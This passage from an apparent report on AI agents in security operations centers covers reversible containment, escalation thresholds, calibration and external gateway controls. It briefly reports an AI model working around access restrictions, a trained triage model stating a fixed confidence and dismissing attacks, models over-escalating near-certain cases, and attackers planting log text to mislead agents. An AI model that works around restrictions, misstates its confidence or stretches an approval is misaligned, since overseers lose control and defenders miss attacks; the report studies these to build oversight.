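| Block an internet address | Yes | Minutes | Legitimate visitors can't connect | Perhaps not, since visitors may just leave |
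| Quarantine an email | Usually | Minutes | The recipient may miss a deadline | Only if someone expects the email |
| Isolate a laptop | Usually | Minutes, or a day if someone must visit it | One person can't work normally | Yes, the user |
| Isolate a domain controller (login server) | Usually | Minutes to hours | People and software across the company may be unable to sign in | Yes, but they may not suspect the SOC |
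| Disable an account | Yes | Minutes | A person or a business process stops | A person will complain, but software may just fail |
| Revoke sessions | No, but users can sign in again | Minutes | Users may lose unsaved work | Users may think it is routine |
| Reset credentials | Not usually, so users get new ones | Minutes for a person, days for software that stores the old ones | Users and software can't sign in | Usually, when a login fails |
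| Stop a process | The program can restart, but its memory is lost | Seconds to hours | A job fails or leaves data half-written | Only if someone depends on the job |
| Delete a file | Only from a copy | Minutes to days | Work that needs the file stops | Perhaps months later |
| Reimage a machine (wipe it and reinstall its software) | Only from a full copy of the disk | Hours to days | The user loses the machine and any files stored only there | The user notices the loss, but may not know it was unnecessary |

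How easily a SOC can reverse an action also depends on the machine. Microsoft warns that devices that connect through a web proxy may not recover from isolation. Once isolated, devices that send all their traffic through a VPN lose contact with Microsoft's security service, which normally delivers the order to reconnect. For Windows machines, the remedy in Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* is to download a script made for that device, copy it over and run it there as an administrator. This could take a day if the machine belongs to a clerk who works from home.

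Stopping a process is harder to reverse than some of the other actions an agent can take. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions in the Action center* lists stopping a process, stopping a service and quarantining a file among the steps that automated investigations can take in the company's small-business product. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* lists an undo option for isolating a device, stopping a service and quarantining a file, but not for stopping a process.

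Quarantining a file is safer than deleting it because the security software keeps a copy. The quarantine action described in Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* also stops running processes and deletes related registry keys (Windows settings), on up to 1,000 devices at once. To reverse it, an administrator runs a command on each device. At five minutes each, 1,000 devices would take about 83 hours, unless the administrator can automate the work. The command also restores every file the company quarantined this way on that device in the last 30 days, so an administrator who wants one harmless file back could also restore malware.

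Blocking an address is one of the easiest actions to reverse, as long as the block stays temporary. In *Optimal countermeasures selection against cyber attacks*, Nespoli, Papamartzivanos and colleagues distinguish short-term reactions, which a SOC can simply remove, from long-term ones such as patches and new firewall controls, which become part of the organization's security policy. A block can also become policy without anyone deciding it should, if nobody remembers to remove it. The detection-rule exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied lasted for years in much the same way.

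### Isolating a hospital server

Suppose an agent finds signs of ransomware on a server that sends brain scans to doctors' screens, and isolates it at 02:10. An analyst realizes that the signs came from backup software and reconnects the server at 02:50. The server is fully restored after 40 minutes, which is quick, but a patient with a suspected stroke may have waited that long for treatment, and reconnecting the server can't undo any resulting injury. SENTINEL-RL's "irreversible" label fits this case better than Microsoft's button does.

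But if the ransomware had been real, leaving the server connected could have let it spread to other servers and block access to the scans, test results and prescriptions for days. Either mistake could injure patients permanently, so a rule against irreversible actions does not settle what to do.

The hospital can reduce the harm by deciding beforehand how to isolate the server. Microsoft's automatic containment blocks only specific ports and directions of traffic on domain controllers and two other kinds of essential server, so they can keep doing their main jobs. A hospital doing the same would have to work out which connections its scans need and keep those open, even though an attacker might use them too. It also needs to know what else runs on the same hardware. Isolating a machine that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual server on it, so someone who approves isolating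 one machine may also cut off the laboratory and the pharmacy.

Microsoft avoids the hardest cases by fully automating isolation only for workstations, and only for a limited time. It says it keeps the precision of these decisions at 99%, so about one isolation in 100 is a mistake. That may be acceptable for office laptops, but a hospital would need to know what each mistake would do before judging whether it would be acceptable for the scan server.

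### Reimaging a machine and losing the evidence

Reimaging can remove malware that an analyst may miss when cleaning the laptop by hand, but wiping the disk can destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. If someone stole the clerk's password through a fake login page, rebuilding the laptop will not stop the thief from using the password elsewhere. If the attacker used a flaw in a program in the standard installation, the rebuilt laptop will have the same flaw.

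Reimaging can also hide the agent's mistake. If the agent misidentified a legitimate program as malware, nobody can examine the program once the disk is wiped. The reimaged laptop runs normally and the agent's record shows a completed response, so a reviewer may count the case as evidence that the agent works.

The usual solution is to isolate the machine, collect evidence and only then reimage it. An isolated device normally stays in contact with Microsoft's security service, and an analyst can download a package of evidence from it. On Windows, the package includes the running processes, network connections, scheduled tasks, the security log, and traces of programs that have run, some of which may remain after a program is deleted. The package isn't a full copy of the disk or memory, so the SOC may also need to copy both in a serious intrusion. NCSA's staff could still study their hijacked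 database server six weeks later because they had kept a copy of it.

Copying a disk takes time, and a company that has to rebuild 500 laptops during a ransomware attack can't examine each one thoroughly. It could keep full copies from a few machines, especially those infected earliest, and collect the smaller package from the rest. Logs already in the SIEM also survive reimaging, but they contain only what the machine sent. Before reimaging a machine, an agent should at least have to confirm that someone has saved the evidence, because it can't be recovered afterward.

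### Dismissing an alert

An analyst can reopen a dismissed alert with one click, so dismissal is one of an agent's most reversible decisions if the test is whether the SOC can restore the earlier state. In practice, it is one of the hardest to reverse, because someone first has to suspect that the alert was real. In the formula, R is a few seconds but N may be weeks or months.

The harm also grows during that time, whereas a wrongly isolated laptop does about as much harm in its second hour as in its first. After the agent wrongly closes an alert, the intruder can steal more passwords, reach more machines and copy customer data. Reopening the alert doesn't recover data that has already been stolen. The company may first learn of the mistake from a ransom note. There seems to be no reliable figure for how long wrongly dismissed attacks stay hidden, partly because a SOC can only count the ones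 it eventually finds.

Security software can report an infection as resolved while it is still active. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) gives figures from Intezer, a company that sells AI for SOCs. In 2025, Intezer scanned the memory of customers' machines after 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 active infections. The customers' own security software had already reported 51% of the infected machines as dealt with. An agent that read only these reports would have had good reason to close the alerts. Intezer has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the deeper investigation, and the article does not explain how the company chose the alerts. Even if the true share is much lower, checking the agent's confidence would not have caught the mistake, because the report it relied on was wrong.

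SENTINEL-RL requires much less human oversight for dismissing alerts than for containment. A person must approve disconnecting any machine, but the system archives alerts below its confidence threshold for "optional human review". To reduce missed attacks, it sends highly uncertain cases to a person and runs a separate statistical detector alongside the agent. Still, in a test on old network data with known attacks, it missed 13% of the attack events. Every archived alert can be recovered, but if a busy SOC never opens the archive, nobody will correct mistakes like those.

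Dismissing an alert that the SOC would never have read does little harm in itself, since the attacker was already there. But closing an alert can make matters worse than leaving it unread. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring center: where autonomy ends and risk begins"), points out that related events may still need checking after an agent has correctly closed one alert. Later analysts may not check them if they take the closure to mean that the machine is clean.

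If an agent dismisses a real attack, the attack may set off more alerts and give the SOC another chance to catch it. But two of the successful attacks at NCSA set off very few alerts, and an agent may close the later alerts for the same wrong reason. A SOC should therefore count dismissal among the actions that are hard to reverse. Requiring a person to approve every dismissal would bring back the original workload, so the most practical way to limit the harm is to find mistaken dismissals sooner.

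### Scoring a response against an attack

Researchers have tried for more than two decades to calculate when a response is worthwhile. In the early 2000s, Lee, Fan and colleagues proposed in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that a system should respond only when the damage from an attack would exceed the cost of responding. They scored each type of attack on both. An attack that gains full control of a machine from outside scores 100 for damage and 60 for response cost. A quick scan for weaknesses scores 2 for damage and 5 for response cost, so the system should only log it.

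They then multiplied the damage by the machine's importance, from 1 for a Windows PC to 5 for a firewall or a DNS server, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The response cost can be multiplied in the same way. An attacker with full control of the DNS server then does 500 points of damage, and the response cost is 300. Both numbers are five times those for the PC, so the rule gives the same answer for both machines.

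The model can add a penalty when a response to a false alarm interrupts legitimate use. This penalty can be as large as the damage from an attack that knocks the machine offline, which is 150 points for the DNS server. It brings the total loss from a mistaken response to 450 points, almost as much as the loss from missing the attack. But the rule for deciding whether to respond doesn't include this penalty or the chance that the alarm is false.

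Later researchers paid more attention to side effects. Kheir, Debar and colleagues (2009), in *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs*, mapped which services depend on which others, because an attack or a response often affects more than its target. Kheir's group also proposed an index called return on response investment, which Institut Mines-Télécom's *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response* (2015) gives in its initial form as

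(I − C − O) / (D + O) × 100

where I is the harm the attack would do if nobody responded, C is the combined harm from the attack and the response, O is the cost of carrying out the response, and D is the response's collateral damage. Suppose that an attack would cost 100. Isolating a server reduces the combined harm to 30, including 20 of collateral damage, and costs 5 to carry out. The index is (100 − 30 − 5) / 25, or 260%. Closer monitoring costs only 1 and does no collateral damage, but leaves 95 of the harm. Its index is 4 / 1, or 400%. Ranking actions by this ratio would favor monitoring, although isolation prevents far more harm.

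Many scores also use a fixed cost for each action. *REACT* (2024), a study of responses to attacks on connected vehicles, distinguishes fixed costs from those that a formula adjusts and those that software recalculates from live data. A fixed cost would not reflect that isolating the clerk's laptop disrupts more work on the evening when payroll runs from it.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) includes duration in its score. In every time step, defenders lose points for an attacker's access to data and for their own active restrictions. Removing an application takes away the machine's full availability value, and restricting a connection takes away half. If that value is 4, removing the application by mistake for 30 steps loses 120 points, and restricting a connection for the same time loses 60. The score captures harm that builds up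 steadily, but not a permanent injury caused by delayed treatment.

### AgentSOC and the missing business information

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, propose a similar score for AI agents. Their prototype uses a language model to suggest what an attacker may be doing, checks which explanations are possible on the network, and ranks responses by

0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

An organization can change the two weights. In the worked example, someone has apparently stolen a finance employee's credentials and is trying to reach a database server.

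| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the employee's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Monitor only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

AgentSOC recommends isolating the workstation, which seems sensible. If the machine were instead the hospital's scan server, and isolating it had a business impact of 1, apparently the highest possible value, the score for isolation would fall to 0.344. That is still more than three times the score for monitoring, so with these weights, no business impact on this scale could make monitoring rank above isolation. As a separate safeguard, AgentSOC sends high-impact plans to an analyst, but the analyst would still see isolation ranked first.

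The formula also leaves out how long a response lasts, whether anyone can reverse it and how likely it is that the agent's verdict is right. In the example, the model was 74% confident in its leading explanation, but this did not affect the ranking. AgentSOC offers ways to roll back its actions, but Roy and Singh tested them only in dry-run mode, on an invented network of 50 machines. The business-impact values came from simplified rules, not from a working company's records.

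Better weights would not solve this last problem, because scoring the isolation of a server requires knowing what the server does, who is responsible for it, what depends on it and what happens if it stops. Antipov lists much the same information and says that real companies often don't have it. The disruption from isolating a server also depends on the time of day, whether another machine can take over, and how long people can work without either machine.

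No study seems to have measured how often a SOC lacks this information when it needs to act, but researchers' methods suggest that the problem is common. *Survivor* (2019), which selects responses for computers under attack, assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are missing, so it uses ratings such as "low" and "high". The cyber-range study got its values from an outside party that had also designed the network's functions, a source that few SOCs have. Lee and colleagues had already warned that trying to put a number on every cost is usually misleading.

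Rough ratings are less misleading, but someone still has to know whether a server matters. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents explain in writing how they weighed data security against availability and business continuity, and predict what would happen if nobody acted. A person can check such an explanation more easily than a score, but an agent that has guessed a server's purpose can still write a plausible one.

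A SOC could measure the gaps in its records by taking the last 50 machines and accounts it contained and checking whether the records at the time listed each one's owner, purpose and dependent systems. If 20 of the 50 records were incomplete, the business-impact scores for 40% of those actions would have been partly guesses. Many systems fill in a missing value with zero or an average. For containment, it would be safer to mark the impact as unknown, so that an agent does not assume an undocumented server is unimportant.

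## When should an agent act, and when should it ask?

An agent that suspects an attack can contain it at once, ask a person, or dismiss the alert. The rule for choosing among these is called an escalation threshold. A SOC can derive one by comparing the average loss from each choice.

Researchers developed rules for when to act and when to ask long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should test the patient if the probability is between the two, and treat without testing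 if it is above the higher one. In a SOC, an analyst's review takes the place of the test.

### Deriving the threshold

The rule needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the alert is a real attack.
- C is the cost of containing something harmless, including everything lost until someone notices the mistake and reverses it.
- D is the damage an attack does while the agent waits for an answer.
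- L is the total loss if the SOC ignores an attack.
- r is the cost of having a person review the case.

Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and that containment stops an attack immediately.

| Choice | Cost if it is an attack | Cost if it is harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | C | (1 − p)C |
| Ask | r + D | r | r + pD |
| Dismiss | L | 0 | pL |

Acting is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)C is less than r + pD, which is the same as

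p > (C − r) / (C + D)

Asking is cheaper than dismissing when r + pD is less than pL, or

p > r / (L − D)

The agent should act above the first threshold, dismiss below the second and ask in between. (Containing a real attack also disrupts work, but a perfect reviewer would order the same containment a little later, so this cost does not affect the choice between acting and asking.)

The first formula omits L because a perfect reviewer would stop the attack anyway. By asking, the SOC risks only the damage done during the wait. If waiting did no damage, the action threshold would be 1 − r/C. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes average cost for an agent that must either act or escalate. Its model suits tasks like loan approval, where nothing gets worse while the application waits for review.

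### A laptop and a domain controller

The dollar amounts below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the machine.

| | Laptop | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful containment (C) | $500 | $500,000 |
| Damage while waiting (D) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss if ignored (L) | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Review (r) | $50 | $50 |
| Ask instead of dismissing above | 0.06% | 0.003% |
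| Act without asking above | 2.2% | 71% |
| Act without asking above, if waiting did no damage | 90% | 99.99% |

For the laptop, the action threshold is (500 − 50) / (500 + 20,000), or about 2%. For the domain controller, it is (500,000 − 50) / (500,000 + 200,000), or about 71%.

An agent acting right at the 2% threshold would isolate about 45 harmless laptops for each compromised one, but asking first would cost about as much. Isolating the 45 harmless laptops costs $22,500. Asking about all 46 would cost $22,300, with $2,300 going to the reviews and $20,000 to the damage done by the one real attack.

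The result depends heavily on D. If the intruder is only mining Bitcoin and the delay costs $500, the laptop's threshold rises from 2% to 45%. A SOC that uses the same value of D for every attack will isolate many machines when it could have waited. The formula also treats each alert separately, but an agent may make the same mistake on 200 laptops in one morning. That would probably cost a company more than 200 separate mistakes spread over a year.

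D also depends on how quickly someone answers. Suppose an attacker on the domain controller does $20,000 of damage a minute. If an analyst answers in two minutes, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 93%. If the answer takes half an hour, the threshold is 45%. Slower answers at night are a reason to give the agent more freedom at 3 a.m. than at noon, but only up to a point, because a mistake made at 3 a.m. may also go unnoticed for longer, which raises C.

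The $50 review cost is probably too low for a busy SOC. At that price, almost every laptop alert is worth reviewing, since even the average alert in the earlier example has a 0.9% chance of being real, far above the 0.06% threshold. A team that cannot read all its alerts also has to count the work that each review displaces, which raises r and moves the two thresholds toward each other. They meet when r reaches C(L − D) / (C + L), which is $398 for the laptop and $360,000 for the domain controller. An overloaded SOC should therefore stop reviewing laptop isolations long before it stops reviewing domain controller isolations.

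Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a simpler rule for deciding which alerts an analyst should see. They assume that a missed attack does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, so an alert should go to an analyst when its probability of being an attack exceeds 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. They compared this rule with the usual 50% cutoff on a public collection of network traffic. One classifier's missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while its false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. They also corrected the classifier's probabilities, so the lower cutoff does not explain the whole change. The test used fixed rules in place of human analysts. The right ratio may also differ from the 10 they assumed. With the laptop's figures, dismissing an attack costs 2,000 times as much as a review.

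The threshold changes again if the agent can do something less drastic. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain system prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. An agent might block only the suspicious connections instead of isolating the domain controller. If a mistaken block cost $50,000 and blocking stopped the attack as well as isolation would, the action threshold would fall from 71% to 20%. If blocking may stop only part of the attack, the agent could do it immediately and ask whether to isolate the controller fully.

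### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. Let m be the share of needed actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and f the share of mistaken actions that the reviewer approves. The average cost of asking becomes

r + p[(1 − m)D + mL] + (1 − p)fC

If the alert is real, the reviewer usually allows containment after some damage (D), but sometimes blocks it, and the company suffers the full loss (L). If the alert is harmless, the reviewer sometimes lets the mistaken containment go ahead anyway (C). The agent should now act without asking when

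p > ((1 − f)C − r) / ((1 − f)C + (1 − m)D + mL)

Microsoft's email trial offers values for m and f, though only for illustration. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts and agreed with 54% of its wrong ones. With these figures, the domain controller's action threshold falls from 71% to about 36%:

(230,000 − 50) / (230,000 + 176,000 + 240,000) ≈ 36%

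The lower threshold also moves, from 0.003% to about 15%, because it is dangerous to ask about a probably harmless alert when the reviewer approves more than half of all mistaken shutdowns. Weak review therefore narrows, from both ends, the range in which asking makes sense.

| Reviewer for the domain controller | Ask instead of dismissing above | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.003% | 71% |
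| Blocks 10% of needed actions, approves 5% of mistaken ones | 1.5% | 56% |
| Blocks 12% of needed actions, approves 54% of mistaken ones | 15% | 36% |

The fall to 36% results from weak review and isn't evidence that the agent deserves more freedom. Suppose p is 50%. The average cost is $250,000 if the agent acts alone, about $100,000 if it asks a perfect reviewer, and about $343,000 if it asks the weak one. With the weak reviewer, acting alone is the better choice, but the agent is as likely to be wrong as before, and the company pays about $150,000 more than it would with a perfect reviewer.

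A SOC that finds its reviewers are weak should try to improve them before loosening the agent's limits. If the weak reviewer approved only 5% of mistaken actions but still blocked 12% of needed ones, asking would cost about $221,000 and would again be the better choice. Hiding the agent's verdict from the reviewer would not be enough. In Bono's trial, analysts who worked without the agent approved slightly fewer mistaken verdicts (48%) but rejected more correct ones (18%), which gives a threshold of 33%.

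This calculation does not justify setting a real threshold at 36%, because judging an email is a different task from deciding whether to disconnect a login server. The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every alert, while people probably make more mistakes on the ambiguous cases that confuse the agent.

### Does more review always help?

A SOC can also consider how much of the agent's work people should review in total. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) presents a mathematical model in which three layers of detectors raise alerts, analysts review some of them, and software acts on the rest. The table shows the effect of reviewing more alerts.

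| Share of alerts reviewed | Chance of acting on an attack | Chance of acting on harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

When analysts review every action, the SOC acts on almost no false alarms, but it also stops fewer attacks. Both results follow from the model's assumptions. Analysts can cancel an action but never add one. They approve only 5% of the actions triggered by false alarms, but they recognize only 90% of real attacks, so they also cancel some actions the SOC needed to take.

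Other assumptions in the model favor automation. Every unreviewed alert leads to a response, and the response always works. Analysts review alerts at random, although starting with the most doubtful alerts or the most important machines would work better. Each layer of detectors misses attacks independently of the others, and analysts never tire. The paper acknowledges these limits and uses no data from a working SOC. However, reviews in the model take no time, so attacks do no damage while alerts wait, which makes review look better than it is.

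Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some but not all alerts is best, but their equations do not support this. Both probabilities in their model change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed. If each mistake does a fixed amount of harm and each review takes a fixed amount of work, the best choice is always to review either every alert or none. Reviewing only some makes sense when alerts differ from one another, but the model does not include such differences.

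The figures are still useful for comparing machines. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. In 1,000 events, raising the review rate from 12% to 100% prevents about 117 mistaken actions but results in about 1.7 more missed attacks, or 68 fewer mistakes for each extra missed attack. If we ignore the cost of the reviews, full review is worse for the laptop, where a missed attack costs 200 times as much as a mistaken isolation, but much better for the domain controller, where it costs only 4 times as much.

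### What a probability has to mean

These thresholds are of little use if p is wrong. An agent is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the alerts it rates at 70% turn out to be attacks, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, a SOC can group old alerts by the agent's stated probability and calculate the share of each group that were attacks. Plotting that share against the stated probability gives a reliability diagram, where a calibrated agent's points lie along the diagonal.

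Calibration alone does not make an agent useful. If 0.9% of a company's alerts are real, an agent that gives every alert a probability of 0.9% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell attacks from harmless alerts. An agent that separates the two well can still make expensive mistakes if its probabilities are too high. Suppose it gives an alert about an attack on the domain controller an 80% chance of being real, when only 60% of such alerts are. It acts, which costs $200,000 on average, when asking a perfect reviewer would have cost about $120,000. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that the average cost rises with the size of a constant error like this one, whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

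The thresholds for dismissal are the hardest to check because they are so small. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of an agent's dismissals are attacks, an auditor would have to investigate about 4,800 dismissals and find no attacks. At $50 per investigation, that would cost $240,000. A SOC can realistically test whether an agent's 70% probability estimates are accurate, but it has to trust much of the agent's confidence in dismissals without testing it.

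Calibration can also fail when an attack is unfamiliar. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained detectors on several types of web attack while withholding one. In one test they withheld path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to read a website's private files. Over 10 training runs, a detector built on the language model ModernBERT rated 37% to 60% of these attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks. When allowed to pass on 5% of harmless requests for review, it passed on only 50% to 81% of the path traversal attacks, compared with nearly all of them when it had trained on that type. Adjusting the detector's probabilities and thresholds using the familiar attacks did not prevent these failures.

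Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, passed on at least 97.6% of every attack type under the same limit, so the failure is not inevitable. However, their makers do not disclose the training data, and the models may have already seen these public attacks. A good reliability diagram for past attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on new ones.

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a smaller study of an open model, reached a similar conclusion about containment. It tested the model on four simulated workflows, including security containment and the release of payments. The model's confidence was inaccurate as shipped. Even after correction, a system that accepted the model's confident answers and escalated the rest missed the error target set in advance, and some of the answers it accepted were wrong about security. The paper recommends that each organization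 check its thresholds on its own cases and recheck them periodically.

Attackers can also influence the logs and messages an agent reads, so a probability that was accurate in testing may be wrong when an attacker is trying to lower it.

### When an empty search looks like good news

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a study from October 2026, shows one way an agent becomes too sure that an alert is harmless. The study replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and had to search the logs themselves before closing or escalating each alert. They missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five reasoning methods they used.

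Many mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One method uses each search result to guide the next search. With it, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. With four of the five methods, the agent dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a machine's name.

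The counts suggest that these dismissals were almost no evidence of whether an alert was real. Across the five methods, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of all alerts in the test.

The agents also investigated no more before closing an alert than before escalating it, and with four of the five methods they had found fewer records when they closed one. Closing an alert should take more investigation, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but may never look again at a closed one.

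The redesigned agent in the same study could dismiss an alert only after it had found a harmless explanation for the activity or completed a thorough search. One part of the system proposed a verdict, another challenged it, and a third decided. The agent averaged 4.8 tool calls, including searches, before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. It took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents per alert, which is cheap compared with a person's review.

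The test was narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The new agent missed all three alerts from scans for network services. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks, but that recording came from the same family of simulated data.

Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on 135 alerts, but each alert came with the recording of network traffic that the model needed to examine. The agents in the October study failed mostly at finding the evidence, so these results don't show whether newer models can find it themselves.

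### The same verdict in a different SOC

Amazon Web Services (AWS) got much better results from its own agent. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) recreated 129 past incident patterns in real cloud accounts and varied them to produce 794 test cases, 475 of them attacks. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases (27%). AWS estimates that experienced human analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 20% to 30% of harmless alerts, but it bases that estimate on everyday SOC work, not on the same 794 cases.

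The agent did worst on harmless cases that resembled malicious programs, of which it flagged more than half. It could read only the log of actions in the cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a machine. A more capable model would have had the same problem. (The paper's results for each type of case add up to about 100 false alarms instead of 85, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

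About 60% of the test cases were attacks, a far higher share than in most SOCs. The table applies the agent's error rates to that mix and to the example company, where 0.9% of alerts are real attacks.

| Share of alerts that are attacks | Chance of an attack if the agent says "malicious" | Chance of an attack if it says "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 5.6% |
| 0.9% | 3.2% | 0.04% |

With the first mix, a "malicious" verdict would be enough for the agent to isolate the domain controller without asking, since the 84% chance of attack is above the 71% threshold. At the example company, the same verdict from the same agent means a 3.2% chance of attack, which is still enough to isolate a laptop, but the agent should ask before isolating the domain controller. A "benign" verdict is more reliable at the example company, where it means a 0.04% chance of attack. The company can let the agent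 close laptop alerts at that level, but a good reviewer should still check alerts about the domain controller.

A SOC therefore can't apply a threshold directly to a vendor's accuracy figures. It has to estimate how common attacks are among its own alerts, and repeat the estimate if it changes its detection rules. Even then, the calculation assumes that the agent makes errors as often on the SOC's alerts as on the test cases.

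### Who applies the threshold?

The simplest way to use these rules would be to write the costs into the agent's instructions and let it decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film ratings. They told each model how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was, then asked it to act on its prediction or escalate. From these choices, they estimated how accurate a prediction had to be for the model to act on it at least half the time.

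GPT-5-mini's threshold was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Two other models tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. Neither size nor maker predicted a model's threshold. The researchers also inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy and found them overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they tested. Replacing one model with another may therefore change how often a SOC's agent acts alone, even if its instructions stay the same.

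Some models make better decisions when told how much worse a wrong action is than escalating. When researchers said that a wrong action was four times as bad and also let GPT-5-mini reason for longer, the share of its decisions that matched the best policy rose from 65% to 87%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 62% to 79%. Training Qwen on worked examples of how to calculate the best choice raised its score to almost 100%, but only when it was given an accuracy figure to use in the calculation. Without one, it made up a figure and its score dropped to about 84%. These were not security tasks, but an agent in a SOC usually has no accuracy figure to use either.

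Training can also give a model a threshold that nobody chose. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small model to triage alerts, giving it 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, and 0.5 for sending an attack to review. A model that maximizes these points should close any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, whereas the laptop's threshold for dismissal is 0.06%. In all six training runs, the model closed more attacks of unfamiliar types than it had before training. Canale suspects that the reward caused this but could not test it directly.

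The alternative is to keep the threshold in ordinary software that the agent can't override. Canale tested this in a simulation of a large company's systems, modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. When Google's Gemini models were free to close alerts, they removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found. A fixed rule then let the model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. With the weaker of two Gemini models, this rule recovered 6 of the 17 dismissed attacks and added about five false alarms a day.

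A more complete system combined that rule with better detection and sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts. In the first three simulations, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it lost 4 of 23. The rule limited the harm the model could do, but much of the improvement came from giving it better alerts.

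The rule also depended on the model's stated confidence, which can be meaningless. Canale's own trained models reported 90% confidence in every answer because every training example contained that number, so the 90% requirement never stopped them from closing anything. A SOC could avoid this by using the agent's record instead of its stated confidence. If analysts investigate 200 of the agent's past "malicious" verdicts on servers and find that 90 were real, then p for the next one is about 45%, whatever confidence the agent states. Assuming a perfect reviewer, 45% is too low for the agent to isolate the domain controller on its own.

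## Which controls let a person stop or reverse an agent in time?

Even with a well-chosen threshold, an agent will act on some wrong verdicts, so a SOC needs controls that limit the harm from each mistake until a person can deal with it. Controls that prevent mistakes often give a real attacker more time, but responding quickly to attacks makes false alarms more harmful. The right combination depends on the action and on whether someone is available to respond.

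### Why limits belong outside the model

A SOC could write "never disable more than five accounts an hour" into the agent's instructions. The agent would probably comply most of the time, but the instruction is only part of the text that influences its actions, and an attacker may have written other parts, such as logs. The agent can also miscount or wrongly treat a case as an exception. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which the company's model, Claude, worked around restrictions on what it could access.

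A permission doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The agent has no password or key that can disable an account, so it has to send a request to a separate program, a gateway, which runs through fixed checks:

1. May this agent take this kind of action?
2. Is the account on a list of protected accounts?
3. How many accounts have agents disabled in the past hour?
4. Does the action need a person's approval, and has someone given it?

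If the request passes, the gateway disables the account with its own credentials and records what it did. Otherwise, the gateway takes no action, regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

The gateway only controls requests that go through it. An agent that can also run scripts on the domain controller could disable accounts from there, so the SOC has to find and close every other route. If the agent has its own identity instead of borrowing an analyst's, the SOC can withdraw the agent's access in an emergency without locking out the analyst. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 recommended separate identities for agents, along with task-specific permissions and audit trails.

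### Approval and veto windows

With an approval gate, the gateway holds each proposed action until an analyst approves it. This prevents the agent from acting on a wrong verdict before anyone has looked at it. But the attack continues during the wait, and the analyst may still approve the mistake. Each approval should cover only the exact action and targets shown to the analyst, and expire after a few minutes. Otherwise, an agent could get permission to disable three accounts and use it an hour later to disable thirty.

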